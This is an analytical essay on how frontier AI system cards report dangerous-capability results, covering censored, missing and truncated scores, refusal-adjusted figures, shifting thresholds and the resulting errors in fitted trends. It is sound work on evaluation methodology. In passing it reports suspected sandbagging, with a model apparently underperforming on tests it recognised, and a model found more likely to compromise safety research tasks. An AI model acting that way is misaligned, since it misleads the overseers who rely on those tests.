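# Censored, qualitative and selectively reported results in frontier model system cards

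## What is a system card, and why are its results hard to turn into a trend?

A system card is the document an AI developer publishes with a new model to report the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lists other names for it, including model card, model report and safety card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 runs past 190 pages and covers topics from coding benchmarks to the welfare of the model. Only about forty of those pages deal with the most severe risks. They centre on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, for example in biology, cyber attack or automated AI research.

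Developers run these tests because their safety frameworks call for them. A safety framework is a company's published protocol for testing its models for severe risks and deciding how to respond to the results. The first dates from September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that also tests models. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in words, that trigger stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The threshold above High is "Critical".

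The evaluation process helps the company decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. At OpenAI, staff first run automated evaluations and compile the results into a report for an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. A model that reaches the High threshold may be released only if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards while it is still in development. Company leadership then accepts or rejects the panel's recommendation. Scores matter a good deal at the start of this process, but the result is a judgement about a threshold, which OpenAI says it bases on all the available evidence.

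Such a judgement can be useful without being precise. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A company can act on that finding, even though it provides no value to plot on a chart. Anthropic likewise applies the protections meant for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, while acknowledging in the Opus 5 card that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has that ability. Applying protections when in doubt is a sensible safety policy.

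To estimate how fast a capability is growing, a forecaster needs scores from the same test, run in the same way, on a series of models with known dates, including unremarkable ones. If the threshold on a test is 60%, scores of 61% and 95% have the same consequence for the release decision, but the 34 points between them may be several model generations of progress. McCaslin and colleagues say outsiders should be able to use published results for forecasting, so that there is time to prepare safeguards, but they find little consistency in how much detail developers report. Reporting doesn't necessarily improve as the stakes rise. Anthropic explains that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it matters less exactly whether a model has crossed it, so the company may discuss the question in less detail. This is reasonable for Anthropic, but it makes it harder for forecasters to tell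 when the threshold was crossed.

### Scores, capability and thresholds

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, defines evaluations as structured tests of a model's capabilities in a given domain. The evaluation score is the numerical result, such as 62 correct answers to 100 biology questions.

People mostly care about those hundred questions as evidence of latent capability, the unobserved ability that analysts infer from scores on several evaluations. If a model improves at the same time on tests of laboratory protocols, reading scientific figures and general science, the simplest explanation is that one underlying ability has risen. The Frontier Model Forum relies on a similar assumption when it advises developers to compare models on general benchmarks that correlate strongly with performance in specialised domains. It also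 warns that two models can score similarly on general tests while one is better in a narrow area that matters for risk. So latent capability is a modelling assumption that is often good but can fail in the areas where a failure would be serious.

A score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, compute and number of attempts that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. In an invented example, the same model might score 40% with one attempt per question and 58% with ten attempts and a code interpreter. In its framework, OpenAI asks testers to use the highest-capability settings and the best available tools, but it still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model.

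Refusals complicate matters further, because a model that declines to answer scores zero, whatever it knows. Developers therefore often test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. The Opus 5 card, for example, includes an evaluation of whether a model can run a covert influence campaign. The released model refused the tasks, so its result doesn't measure skill. The helpful-only version attempted them and fell well short of running a campaign on its own. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that a helpful-only variant of the newer model did better than Opus 5 on this type of evaluation. However, Anthropic describes the July version as having no safeguards and the September one as having "reduced safety training". If that is a real difference and not just looser wording, it could account for some of the measured change.

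The remaining term, indicative threshold, means a score on one evaluation that the developer treats as a sign that a capability threshold may be near or crossed. For example, a developer might decide in advance to look harder at the self-improvement threshold if a model scores 70% on a test of debugging research code. Capability thresholds are described in words, so it takes judgement to decide what score should count as a sign of one. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and no test score corresponds exactly to "many". Outsiders also may not learn what score would have counted. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on an Anthropic card of November 2026, complains that the biology scores had gone up again and that readers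 still needed to know how high a score would have triggered the next threshold.

Developers also change their thresholds. In the second version of its framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and split its "model autonomy" category into separate ones. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to two thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for novel chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI was rewriting its framework again that same month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. "Not crossed" may therefore refer to different thresholds before and after such a change.

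### Censored, missing, truncated or just noisy

A system card can lack a usable score for several different reasons, which are easy to lump together as "gaps". For example, a hypothetical developer might run the same 100-question evaluation on four successive models, with a published indicative threshold of 60%.

| Model | Score in-house | What the developer publishes | What an outsider has |
|---|---|---|---|
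| A | 38% | The score | A number with measurement error |
| B | 52% | "Below the indicative threshold" | A censored result: somewhere from 0% to just under 60% |
| C | 66% | A system card without this evaluation | A missing result |
| D | 71% | Nothing, since the model stays internal | Nothing, and no reason to look (truncation) |

A result is censored when a reader can tell that it lies above, below or between stated values but doesn't know it exactly. Model B's score is censored because the reader knows only that it is below 60%. How informative that is depends on the threshold's value. If the developer had not disclosed the 60% threshold, the reader would know only that the score was below an unknown number.

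A result is missing when the reader knows that the model and the test exist but has no score. Model C could have scored anything from 0% to 100%. The result counts as missing whether the developer ran the test and didn't report the score or never ran it, though which of these happened may greatly affect what one should guess the score to be.

With truncation, the model or test never enters the record, so an outsider cannot even count what is absent. Such cases occasionally come to light. In the same commentary on Mythos 5.2, thezvi points out that METR's recent estimate of how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic referred to an internal system, Model 4, whereas Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. The first public mention of Model 4 changed its scores from truncated to missing, which is easier to handle because an analyst can at least leave a row for the model in the table. Anthropic's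 August risk report has a section on how it covers unreleased models, and disclosure of this kind also turns truncated results into missing ones.

Measurement error is the gap between a published score and the score an ideal test would have produced. Part of it comes from luck in the choice of questions. If a model has a 60% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 independent questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The difference between the scores of two such models, each tested on its own set of questions, has a standard error of about 6.9 points, so an apparent gain of eight points is weak evidence of a real one. Adding questions reduces this kind of error but doesn't correct for poor elicitation, which biases scores downward.

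The trend a forecaster draws also depends on which test results they have. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, its own higher-level biology tests showed only slight progress over the previous Astra, and its lower-level ones showed a slight decline. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and underperformed on them, but the evaluations may instead have measured different skills.

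### Three reasons for a blank

The most important thing about a missing result is why it is missing. The standard classification, which goes back to a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin, distinguishes three kinds of missing data. Let Y be the score that a model got, or would have got, on a test. Let X be everything else the reader can see about the model, such as its release date and its published scores on other tests. Let R be 1 if the score appears in the card and 0 if it does not. The three kinds differ in what the probability that R = 1 depends on.

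A result is missing completely at random if the probability that it is reported does not depend on anything about the model, so that P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1). For example, the contractor who grades the answers might have a power cut in launch week, leading the developer to skip the test. The forecaster then has one fewer point and a wider margin of error, but the remaining points are a fair sample.

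Results are missing at random if the probability that a score is reported may depend on what the reader can see but, given that, does not depend on the score itself. In symbols, P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1 | X), where R = 1 means the score is reported, Y is the score and X is what the reader can see. Suppose a developer skips an expensive test whenever a new model scores below its predecessor on a public benchmark. Weaker models then go untested more often, so the skipping is not random in the everyday sense. But among models with the same benchmark score, the skipped ones are no different on average from the tested ones, so a forecaster can use the benchmark to fill the gap. Anthropic's policy may come close to this. For some models that do not push the frontier of capability, the company may omit expensive studies such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task.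 The policy fits the definition only if outsiders can see the evidence on which Anthropic judges a model to be behind the frontier. If that judgement rests on unpublished internal scores, the results may be missing at random given what the developer can see, but not given what the reader can see.

The difficult case is a result that is missing not at random, also called informative missingness. This means that the probability of seeing the score depends on the score itself, even after accounting for everything visible. A developer might skip a test because its staff have used the model for weeks and expect an alarming score, or because they expect a dull one and see no point in paying for the test. The skipped test is evidence of a different kind of score in each case, and an outsider may not know which case applies.

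Rubin showed that for the two milder kinds of missingness, an analyst who works from a likelihood (the probability of the observed data under a model) can usually ignore the process that made the gaps, provided that the parameters governing which scores are skipped are separate from those governing the scores. The analyst cannot ignore that process when missingness is informative. Readers cannot tell from the published data which kind they have, because checking would require the missing scores. Censoring is easier to handle. Whether model B's score appears as a number or as "below 60%" may well depend on the score, but the reader knows the bound and can use it.

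OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, placed all three models in that family below High for AI self-improvement. By November, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met the threshold, and it described Astra as its first "externally released" model to do so. These verdicts don't establish that OpenAI's models first crossed the threshold between July and November. A model exists for some time before its card is published, an internal model may have met the threshold earlier, and either verdict could be wrong, since both rest on imperfect tests and on judgement. What can we infer from such a record about how fast capabilities are growing and when a model first crossed a given threshold?

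## In what forms do developers report or leave out results?

Results in system cards take more forms than exact scores, verdicts and blanks, and one card often mixes several. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, gives biology scores to two decimal places, shows research-engineering scores only in charts, and states that the model is below the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

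A score with its sample size is the most informative form. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's November release, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities. The least informative option is to publish nothing, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune. Google often gives something in between, a verdict on whether a model has reached a capability level or may be near it. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' testing, lists a Google model that had set off an early warning for cyber attack but had not reached the corresponding capability level. In a safety report that thezvi quotes at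 length, Google wrote that it could not rule out that the newer Gemini 4 Argon was approaching that level.

Each form leaves the reader with a different set of possible scores.

| Form | Example | Scores it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score with sample size | Mythos 5.2 rediscovers 89.6% of 1,829 vulnerabilities | About 88% to 91%, allowing for luck |
| Score with and without refusals | GPT-6 Astra on TroubleshootingBench: 48.44%, or 63.46% with refusals counted as successes | 48.44% to 63.46% |
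| Score in a chart only | GPT-6 Astra on KernelGen 1P, a coding test | Whatever the axis allows, perhaps give or take two points |
| Highest of several snapshots | Opus 5 on a virology task: 0.802 | For the released version, 0 to 0.802 |
| Range | Earlier Claude models on an internal task: "around half to three quarters" | Roughly 50% to 75% |
| Above or below a threshold | GPT-6 Astra: Critical in cybersecurity, below High in AI self-improvement | Everything on that side of a level defined in words |
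| Above an alert, below the level | A Google model in 2025, on cyber attack | Between the alert score and the level |
| "Cannot rule out" | Gemini 4 Argon, on cyber attack | From somewhere below the level to the top of the scale |
| "Comparable to" an earlier model | Opus 5 and Mythos 5, on AI research | Mythos 5's result, give or take an unstated margin |
| Silence | GPT-4.1 | The whole scale, unless other evidence narrows it |

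### Numbers that need interpreting

Readers can use the sample size to work out how much chance could have affected a score. For Mythos 5.2, a 95% confidence interval spans less than three percentage points. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, a test of breaking into software similar to the company's internal systems, has only 22 challenges. OpenAI reports that Astra solved ten of them, or 45.5%, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 65%. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved one. Astra is almost certainly better, but 22 challenges are too few to show by how much.

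Refusals also make a model's score uncertain, so OpenAI publishes two figures. Suppose a model answers a share s of the questions correctly and refuses a share r. The raw score, s, counts every refusal as a failure, while the refusal-adjusted score, s + r, counts every refusal as a success. If the model did its best on the questions it didn't refuse, its score without refusals would lie between the two.

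On TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about errors in laboratory protocols, Astra scored 48.44% raw and 63.46% adjusted, which counts refusals as correct. Both scores are above the indicative threshold of 36.4%, the 80th percentile among PhD experts who took the test. The refusals matter more on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33% raw (38 questions) and 90.00% adjusted (54 questions), and OpenAI treats this as above the threshold. Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right to reach 80%.

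That seems likely, given how well it did on the rest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, leaves refused questions out of its calculations, which gives s / (1 − r). On the 60-question test, that would be 38 out of 44, or 86%. This is a reasonable estimate if the refused questions are about as hard as the others, but a model may well refuse the most specialised ones. The same set of answers can therefore be reported as 63%, 86% or 90%, so a forecaster needs to know which convention a developer used.

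Adjusted scores, and any trend line drawn through them, can also rise because models become more reluctant to answer. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training. In an appendix on two sister models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI gives one figure per test without labelling it raw or adjusted. A label would be useful for Sol's 79.2% on the 60-question test, which is just below the 80% threshold.

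Results shown only in charts usually cause less trouble. For KernelGen 1P, a test of writing fast code for OpenAI's own hardware, the company calls Astra's performance strong and shows the score only in a chart. A careful reader can often read such a score off the chart to within a point or two. Sometimes the chart is a curve, though, and the reader has to decide which point on it counts as the score. For ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges about exploiting known software flaws, OpenAI plots success against the amount of text the model generates. In the launch announcement, however, it gives scores of 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

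For the automated tests in the biology section of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic tested several snapshots (versions of the model saved during training) and a helpful-only version, and published the highest score on each test. This is a sensible way to estimate the most the model could do, which is what matters for a safety decision. But the highest scores on different tests may come from different versions, and the version customers use may have scored lower on all of them. On two long virology tasks, the highest scores were 0.802 and 0.872, against a benchmark of 0.80. If the released version scored more than 0.002 below the maximum on the first task, it fell short of the benchmark. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of snapshots tested, which can distort a trend fitted to these scores.

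OpenAI sometimes reports a maximum too, but it also gives the individual scores. On one of its new biology tests, Astra scored 0.42 and a helpful-only version scored 0.45. A later summary table lists the higher score with a note that it came from the helpful-only version, so readers can use whichever score is appropriate.

### Before and after safeguards

Developers add safeguards in layers. They train the model to refuse some requests, run classifiers that block others, and restrict who gets access. A model's test score depends on which layers the testers left on.

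Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has stronger safeguards. According to Help Net Security, when Fable's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. An outsider who ran a cybersecurity test through Fable could therefore be partly measuring Opus 4.8's performance.

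To measure capability, testers generally need to switch the safeguards off. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accordingly defines its thresholds as levels at which a model could pose severe risk without additional mitigations. OpenAI reports results from helpful-only models on its more advanced biology tests, and SecureBio tested Astra with the production classifiers off. Anthropic disabled the safeguards on Opus 5.5 when it compared how well that model and Mythos 5.2 find vulnerabilities. But in the Opus 5 card, Anthropic uses the final model with its safeguards unless it specifies otherwise, so readers have to check the conditions in each section.

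A helpful-only version can score lower than the model with refusals, so a single helpful-only score is not automatically an upper bound. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version scored 0.35. The difference could be due to chance, or removing the refusals could have made the model slightly worse at the task.

Risk ratings are harder to convert into estimates of capability, because they cover the model and its safeguards together and depend on the company's confidence. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. A reader could mistake the higher rating for a measured increase in the new model's danger, which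 Anthropic didn't claim.

### Alerts, "cannot rule out" and "comparable to"

Google calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and it sets lower alert thresholds on its tests as an early warning. The Google model that the Future of Life Institute listed in November 2025 had crossed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, which concerns help with cyber attacks, but Google judged that it had not reached the level itself. This result is more informative than just "below" the level, because it rules out low scores as well as very high ones. However, the two bounds are on different scales, since the alert is based on a test result and the level is described in words.

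Several models in a row can also reach an alert threshold. Google again disclosed that a model had reached the cyber alert threshold in its February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of companies' published terms. ConductAtlas infers from this that the model is better at cyber tasks than its predecessor. But if both models were above the alert threshold and below the capability level, they would get the same verdict regardless of how much the newer one had improved.

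With Gemini 4 Argon, Google moved to reporting that it "cannot rule out" that the model, without mitigations, is approaching the threshold. thezvi quotes this finding for three areas: help with cyber attacks, information useful for biological weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight. The wording is compatible with a model somewhat below, at or past the threshold, but it shows that Google's tests no longer support a confident "no". A developer might reach that point because the model improved, the old tests became too easy, or its staff became more cautious, and the verdict alone doesn't distinguish these explanations.

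Google DeepMind explains on its website that its model cards summarise the results that its safety reports give in full. Argon's card has 14 pages and its safety report has 217, by thezvi's count. A dataset built from the cards alone would contain verdicts where the reports may give scores. Even in the long report, thezvi found many scores hard to interpret. He also complains that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. The clearest case concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users.

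Sometimes a developer publishes the score but not the threshold. OpenAI tested Astra on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, and Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of them. OpenAI describes this as below its indicative threshold for High but doesn't state the threshold in the text, so the threshold is censored, known only to be above 78.05%. In an appendix added later that month, OpenAI described the same test result as below the Critical threshold. That may be a slip, but it is a weaker claim, because it could also be true of a model that had passed High.

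Companies can also set different thresholds on the same test. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a set of virology questions from SecureBio on which human experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic considers a score of 22.1% or higher notable, while OpenAI uses a threshold of 31%, its estimate of the 80th percentile of experts. A model that scored 27% would meet only Anthropic's threshold, though current models score well above both.

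Developers sometimes report a result only by comparing one model with another. A forecaster can use such comparisons to rank the models, but not to calculate how fast they are improving. Anthropic judged Opus 5's AI research capabilities comparable to those of Mythos 5, but gave no margin for "comparable". In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5's performance in cybersecurity, which sets a lower bound. In its June card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier compared with stronger models, which sets an upper bound. If the earlier model's own result was only a verdict, then calling the next model "comparable" is just as vague.

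Ranges are rarer, and some of them come through third parties. In his commentary on Mythos 5.2, thezvi quotes METR's summary of results that Anthropic had given METR. In that summary, Mythos 5.2 "nearly saturates" a long task on which previous models solved "around half to three quarters", and it solves "a clear majority" of a set of research tasks that each represent about a month of academic work. An analyst could use these as coarse measurements, for example by reading "a clear majority" as above 50%.

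### From test results to overall judgements

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions put more weight on tests that could rule a dangerous capability out (the model scores so low that it must be below the threshold) or in (it scores so high that it must be above). Under the new policy, test results feed into a broader judgement about risk. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model to explain how that model changes the company's risk assessment, and occasionally publishes a Risk Report covering all its models and safeguards together.

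The Opus 5 card, for example, reports that the model cleared at least the lower benchmark on all of Anthropic's automated biology tests except the one on DNA screening. On the tests relevant to novel weapons, it did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 in this area and did not cross the threshold.

Part of the evidence was a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Anthropic ran an early snapshot of Opus 5 twice. One run produced 17 unranked designs, and the other produced none because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not done this experiment at scale.

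I think the judgement is plausible, since an agent that can't finish a project is less useful than its test scores suggest. But it creates a problem for forecasters, because Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on the scores and ranks behind it in the judgement. Part of that difference comes from three runs that no earlier model went through.

thezvi notes that Google's Argon report includes new holistic assessments of AI research automation and loss of control, and he regards this as a trend across developers. He thinks this approach works at a company with a strong safety culture but fails at one that treats it as a formality. He considers the major developers' practical decisions reasonable so far, but says no company is willing to commit itself in advance.

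Sources disagree on whether Mythos 5.2 crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research, which is met if AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress. thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits of the model behind the estimate gave 2 or higher. Anthropic's system card put Mythos 5.2 below the threshold. The next day, by thezvi's account, the company acknowledged in an update to its S-1, the filing for a stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models, which its policy allows. Anyone who compiled verdicts only from system cards would have recorded "not crossed" and missed the change.

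### Silence

Developers sometimes explain why they left out a result. Anthropic ran no expert red-teaming (in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model) and no uplift trials on biology for Opus 5, saying the model was no more capable than Mythos 5. It also did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons. OpenAI skipped its advanced biology tests for GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier ones. OpenAI also published Luna's scores on the easier tests, so outsiders can check this reason and have some basis for estimating the missing results.

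Readers have to notice other gaps themselves. In the July 2025 edition of its comparison, the Future of Life Institute found that Meta mentioned chemical and biological testing without giving any quantitative results. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers dangerous capabilities in three domains: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. They do not include automated AI research, which OpenAI and Anthropic both assess. A reader going through xAI's results one by one could easily miss this omission, because the card has no empty row for it.

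When a developer publishes no safety report for a model, its other statements may still give some evidence of what the model can do. OpenAI justified the lack of a safety report for GPT-4.1 by pointing out that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. According to Fortune, OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published safety results. These comparisons place GPT-4.1 roughly between GPT-4o and o3 in general ability. They are much weaker evidence about any particular dangerous capability, and Fortune raised the question of whether GPT-4.1 might exceed a threshold that GPT-4o had not.

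### What changes from one card to the next

Developers don't always report a test in enough system cards to show a trend. Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 contains five cybersecurity tests. Its cards for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 followed in September and November, with cards for other models in between.

| Evaluation | Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5.1 (September) | Mythos 5.2 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
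| ExploitBench | Reported | Reported | Reported, close to saturation |
| OSS-Fuzz | Reported | Reported | Reported as Binary Exploitation Benchmark |
| Firefox 147 | Reported | Reported | Not in thezvi's account |
| ExploitGym | New | Reported | 341 of 869 |
| CyScenarioBench | New | Not named in the summary | Reported, with substantial progress |
| CVE Rediscovery | Not among the five | Not named in the summary | 89.6% of 1,829 |

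ExploitGym is the most promising series here because it appears in all three cards and scores can still rise, although thezvi notes that some of its challenges cannot be solved. ExploitBench also continues, but a model near the maximum score has little room to improve. OSS-Fuzz has a new name, and an analyst should check that the tasks and scoring are unchanged before combining the old and new results. CVE Rediscovery, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, comes from November's release, where Anthropic gave scores for Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

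OpenAI changed its cyber tests even more between its July card for GPT-5.6 and its September card for Astra. It retired two tests because models had saturated them and replaced a third with newer benchmarks and expert assessments. It also changed the scoring of two tests without renaming them. On ExploitBench, it adopted a slightly different metric and updated its infrastructure, which raised scores a little. On SEC-Bench Pro, it replaced the public grader after finding that the grader's errors limited how high scores could go. Later that month, OpenAI reported results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna on five of Astra's six automated cyber tests. It reported none for SRE-Bench, on which Astra had solved 99.2% of the challenges when given four attempts at each.

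OpenAI handled the change to its biology tests better. It retired two of its three advanced tests and introduced three new ones, but it ran Astra on the retired tests a final time and GPT-5.6 Sol on the new ones. Both models therefore have scores on both sets, so an analyst can connect the old series to the new one. OpenAI kept the remaining original test, which involves predicting the behaviour of a virus used in gene therapy. Scores on that test barely changed, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.529, Astra at 0.528 and GPT-6 Sol at 0.534, against a threshold of 0.600.

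Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes AAV capsid packaging prediction, a test with nearly the same name as OpenAI's and also developed with Dyno Therapeutics. The two sets of scores shouldn't be compared as one series, because OpenAI gives its models 5,000 labelled examples to learn from and measures how well they rank new ones, while Anthropic gives its models no labels for the test sequences and measures how well they separate successes from failures.

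Developers sometimes keep a test the same but highlight different results. Anthropic has a task in which models predict and design RNA sequences, and it compares their results with those of 57 human participants. In earlier cards it reported how well a model's predictions matched the data overall and the score of its best design. The Opus 5 card added the accuracy of predictions for the top 5% of sequences and the median design score, which Anthropic said better separate recent models. The new measures also make Opus 5 look stronger, because its best designs were comparable to Mythos 5's but its median design score was higher. Choosing a measure after seeing which one separates the models can exaggerate their differences. Anthropic reduced this problem by continuing to report the old measures and applying its benchmarks only to those.

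A published score may change later. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the values it published at launch. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's July score with Astra's September score could therefore mix a change in the model with a change in the test. It is safer to compare the two scores in the September card, but the July figure is still worth keeping, with its date.

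Developers also change their cards after publication. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort setting it had reported for Fable's best result on one benchmark. After releasing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic renamed its internal capability index, which it had adapted from a public index, so that readers would not confuse the two. Both companies list such changes in dated logs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) includes a notice that Google may update its cards, for example with new evaluations.

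### What outside reviewers found

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed the reporting and did not test the models. Its summary, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark scores because these depended on internal testing software, proprietary methods, large amounts of computing power or settings that the public version of the model doesn't offer. The centre found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

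Simula's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in Mythos 5's safety results quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The UK's AI Security Institute had found the model about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling self-harm risks. Simula sees a comparable pattern in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. These results mostly concern behaviour rather than dangerous capabilities, but someone collecting data from the summary alone could miss the declines, all of which appear in the full results.

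Simula also credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with others and about contamination, where test material ends up in the training data. But it criticises Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about contamination. It also criticises a background safeguard that reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without users being told. Outsiders who tested the public model on those tasks would have got lower scores without knowing why.

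## How does a trend go wrong when gaps and verdicts are ignored?

We invented the series below so that we would know the true scores and could measure how far a fitted trend can stray from them. A developer releases a model every half-year and runs the same evaluation on each, with a published indicative threshold of 50%. Time t is the number of half-years since model A. These six models are unrelated to the four in the earlier table on censoring.

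| Model | t | True score | What the system card gives | Weight in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12% | 12% | −0.143 |
| B | 1 | 20% | 20% | −0.086 |
| C | 2 | 31% | "Below the 50% threshold" | −0.029 |
| D | 3 | 45% | Nothing | +0.029 |
| E | 4 | 60% | 60% | +0.086 |
| F | 5 | 73% | "Above the threshold" | +0.143 |

Forecasters often summarise such a series with a least-squares line, the straight line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the scores. Its slope is a weighted sum of the scores:

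slope = Σ (t − 2.5)/17.5 × score

Here 2.5 is the average of the six dates, and 17.5 is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The true scores give a slope of 219.5/17.5, or about 12.5 points per half-year.

An error in one score changes the slope in proportion to that score's weight. A ten-point error in C's score changes the slope by 0.3 points, while the same error in F's changes it by 1.4. The newest model in a series is often the one that has just passed a threshold, so a verdict may replace the score with the largest weight. The weights add up to zero, so the same error in all six scores doesn't change the slope.

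### Three shortcuts

An outsider has three scores, two verdicts and a blank, and might try any of the following.

| Shortcut | Scores in the fit | Slope per half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Drop C, D and F | 12, 20, 60 | 12.3 |
| Write 50% for both verdicts, drop D | 12, 20, 50, 60, 50 | 8.7 |
| Write the midpoints, 25% and 75%, drop D | 12, 20, 25, 60, 75 | 13.0 |

Dropping every result without a number gives the estimate closest to the true 12.5, but only because A, B and E happen to lie near the line through all six models. The estimate also depends heavily on E, the only late model left. A five-point error in E's score would move the slope by 1.3 points, compared with 0.4 if all six scores were available. There is also no general reason to expect the dropped models to resemble the rest. Hartgers and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluation of regression methods when immunological measurements are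 constrained by detection limits*, point out that values too low for an instrument to measure can't count as missing at random, since they are missing because they are low.

Writing 50% for both verdicts distorts the trend most. It raises C by 19 points and lowers F by 23, and nearly all of the error in the slope comes from F. It also makes F look ten points worse than E, which nothing in the cards supports.

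Midpoints do better here because F's true score of 73% is close to 75%. But suppose F had scored 95%. The cards would read exactly the same, all three shortcuts would give the same answers as before, and the true slope would be 15.7. No choice of substitute value can fix this, since the cards don't contain the information that separates the two cases. (A later section works out the full range of slopes that these cards allow.)

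### What environmental scientists learned about substitution

Environmental chemists have worked with results like C's for decades. When a pollutant's concentration is too low for an instrument to detect reliably, the laboratory reports only that it is below the detection limit. The usual remedy was to substitute a fraction of the limit, often half, and treat it as a measurement. Helsel (2006), in *Fabricating data*, concluded from two decades of research that this practice produces poor estimates and commonly obscures trends. It can hide real relationships or create false ones, and he considers it generally unacceptable in scientific research.

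Sköld (2023), in *Trend detection with non-detects in long-term monitoring, a mixed model approach*, demonstrates both errors using Sweden's marine monitoring programme, which tracks about 100 contaminants in fish, mussels and bird eggs. Sweden completely banned one of them, lindane, in 1989. At one site, lindane in herring fell steadily until it reached the laboratory's reporting limit in the mid-2000s, and every result since 2008 has been below that limit. Sköld extended the series to 2030 with more results below the limit and refitted the trend year by year. With substituted values in place of those results, the estimated decline weakened towards zero because each new year added roughly the same number.

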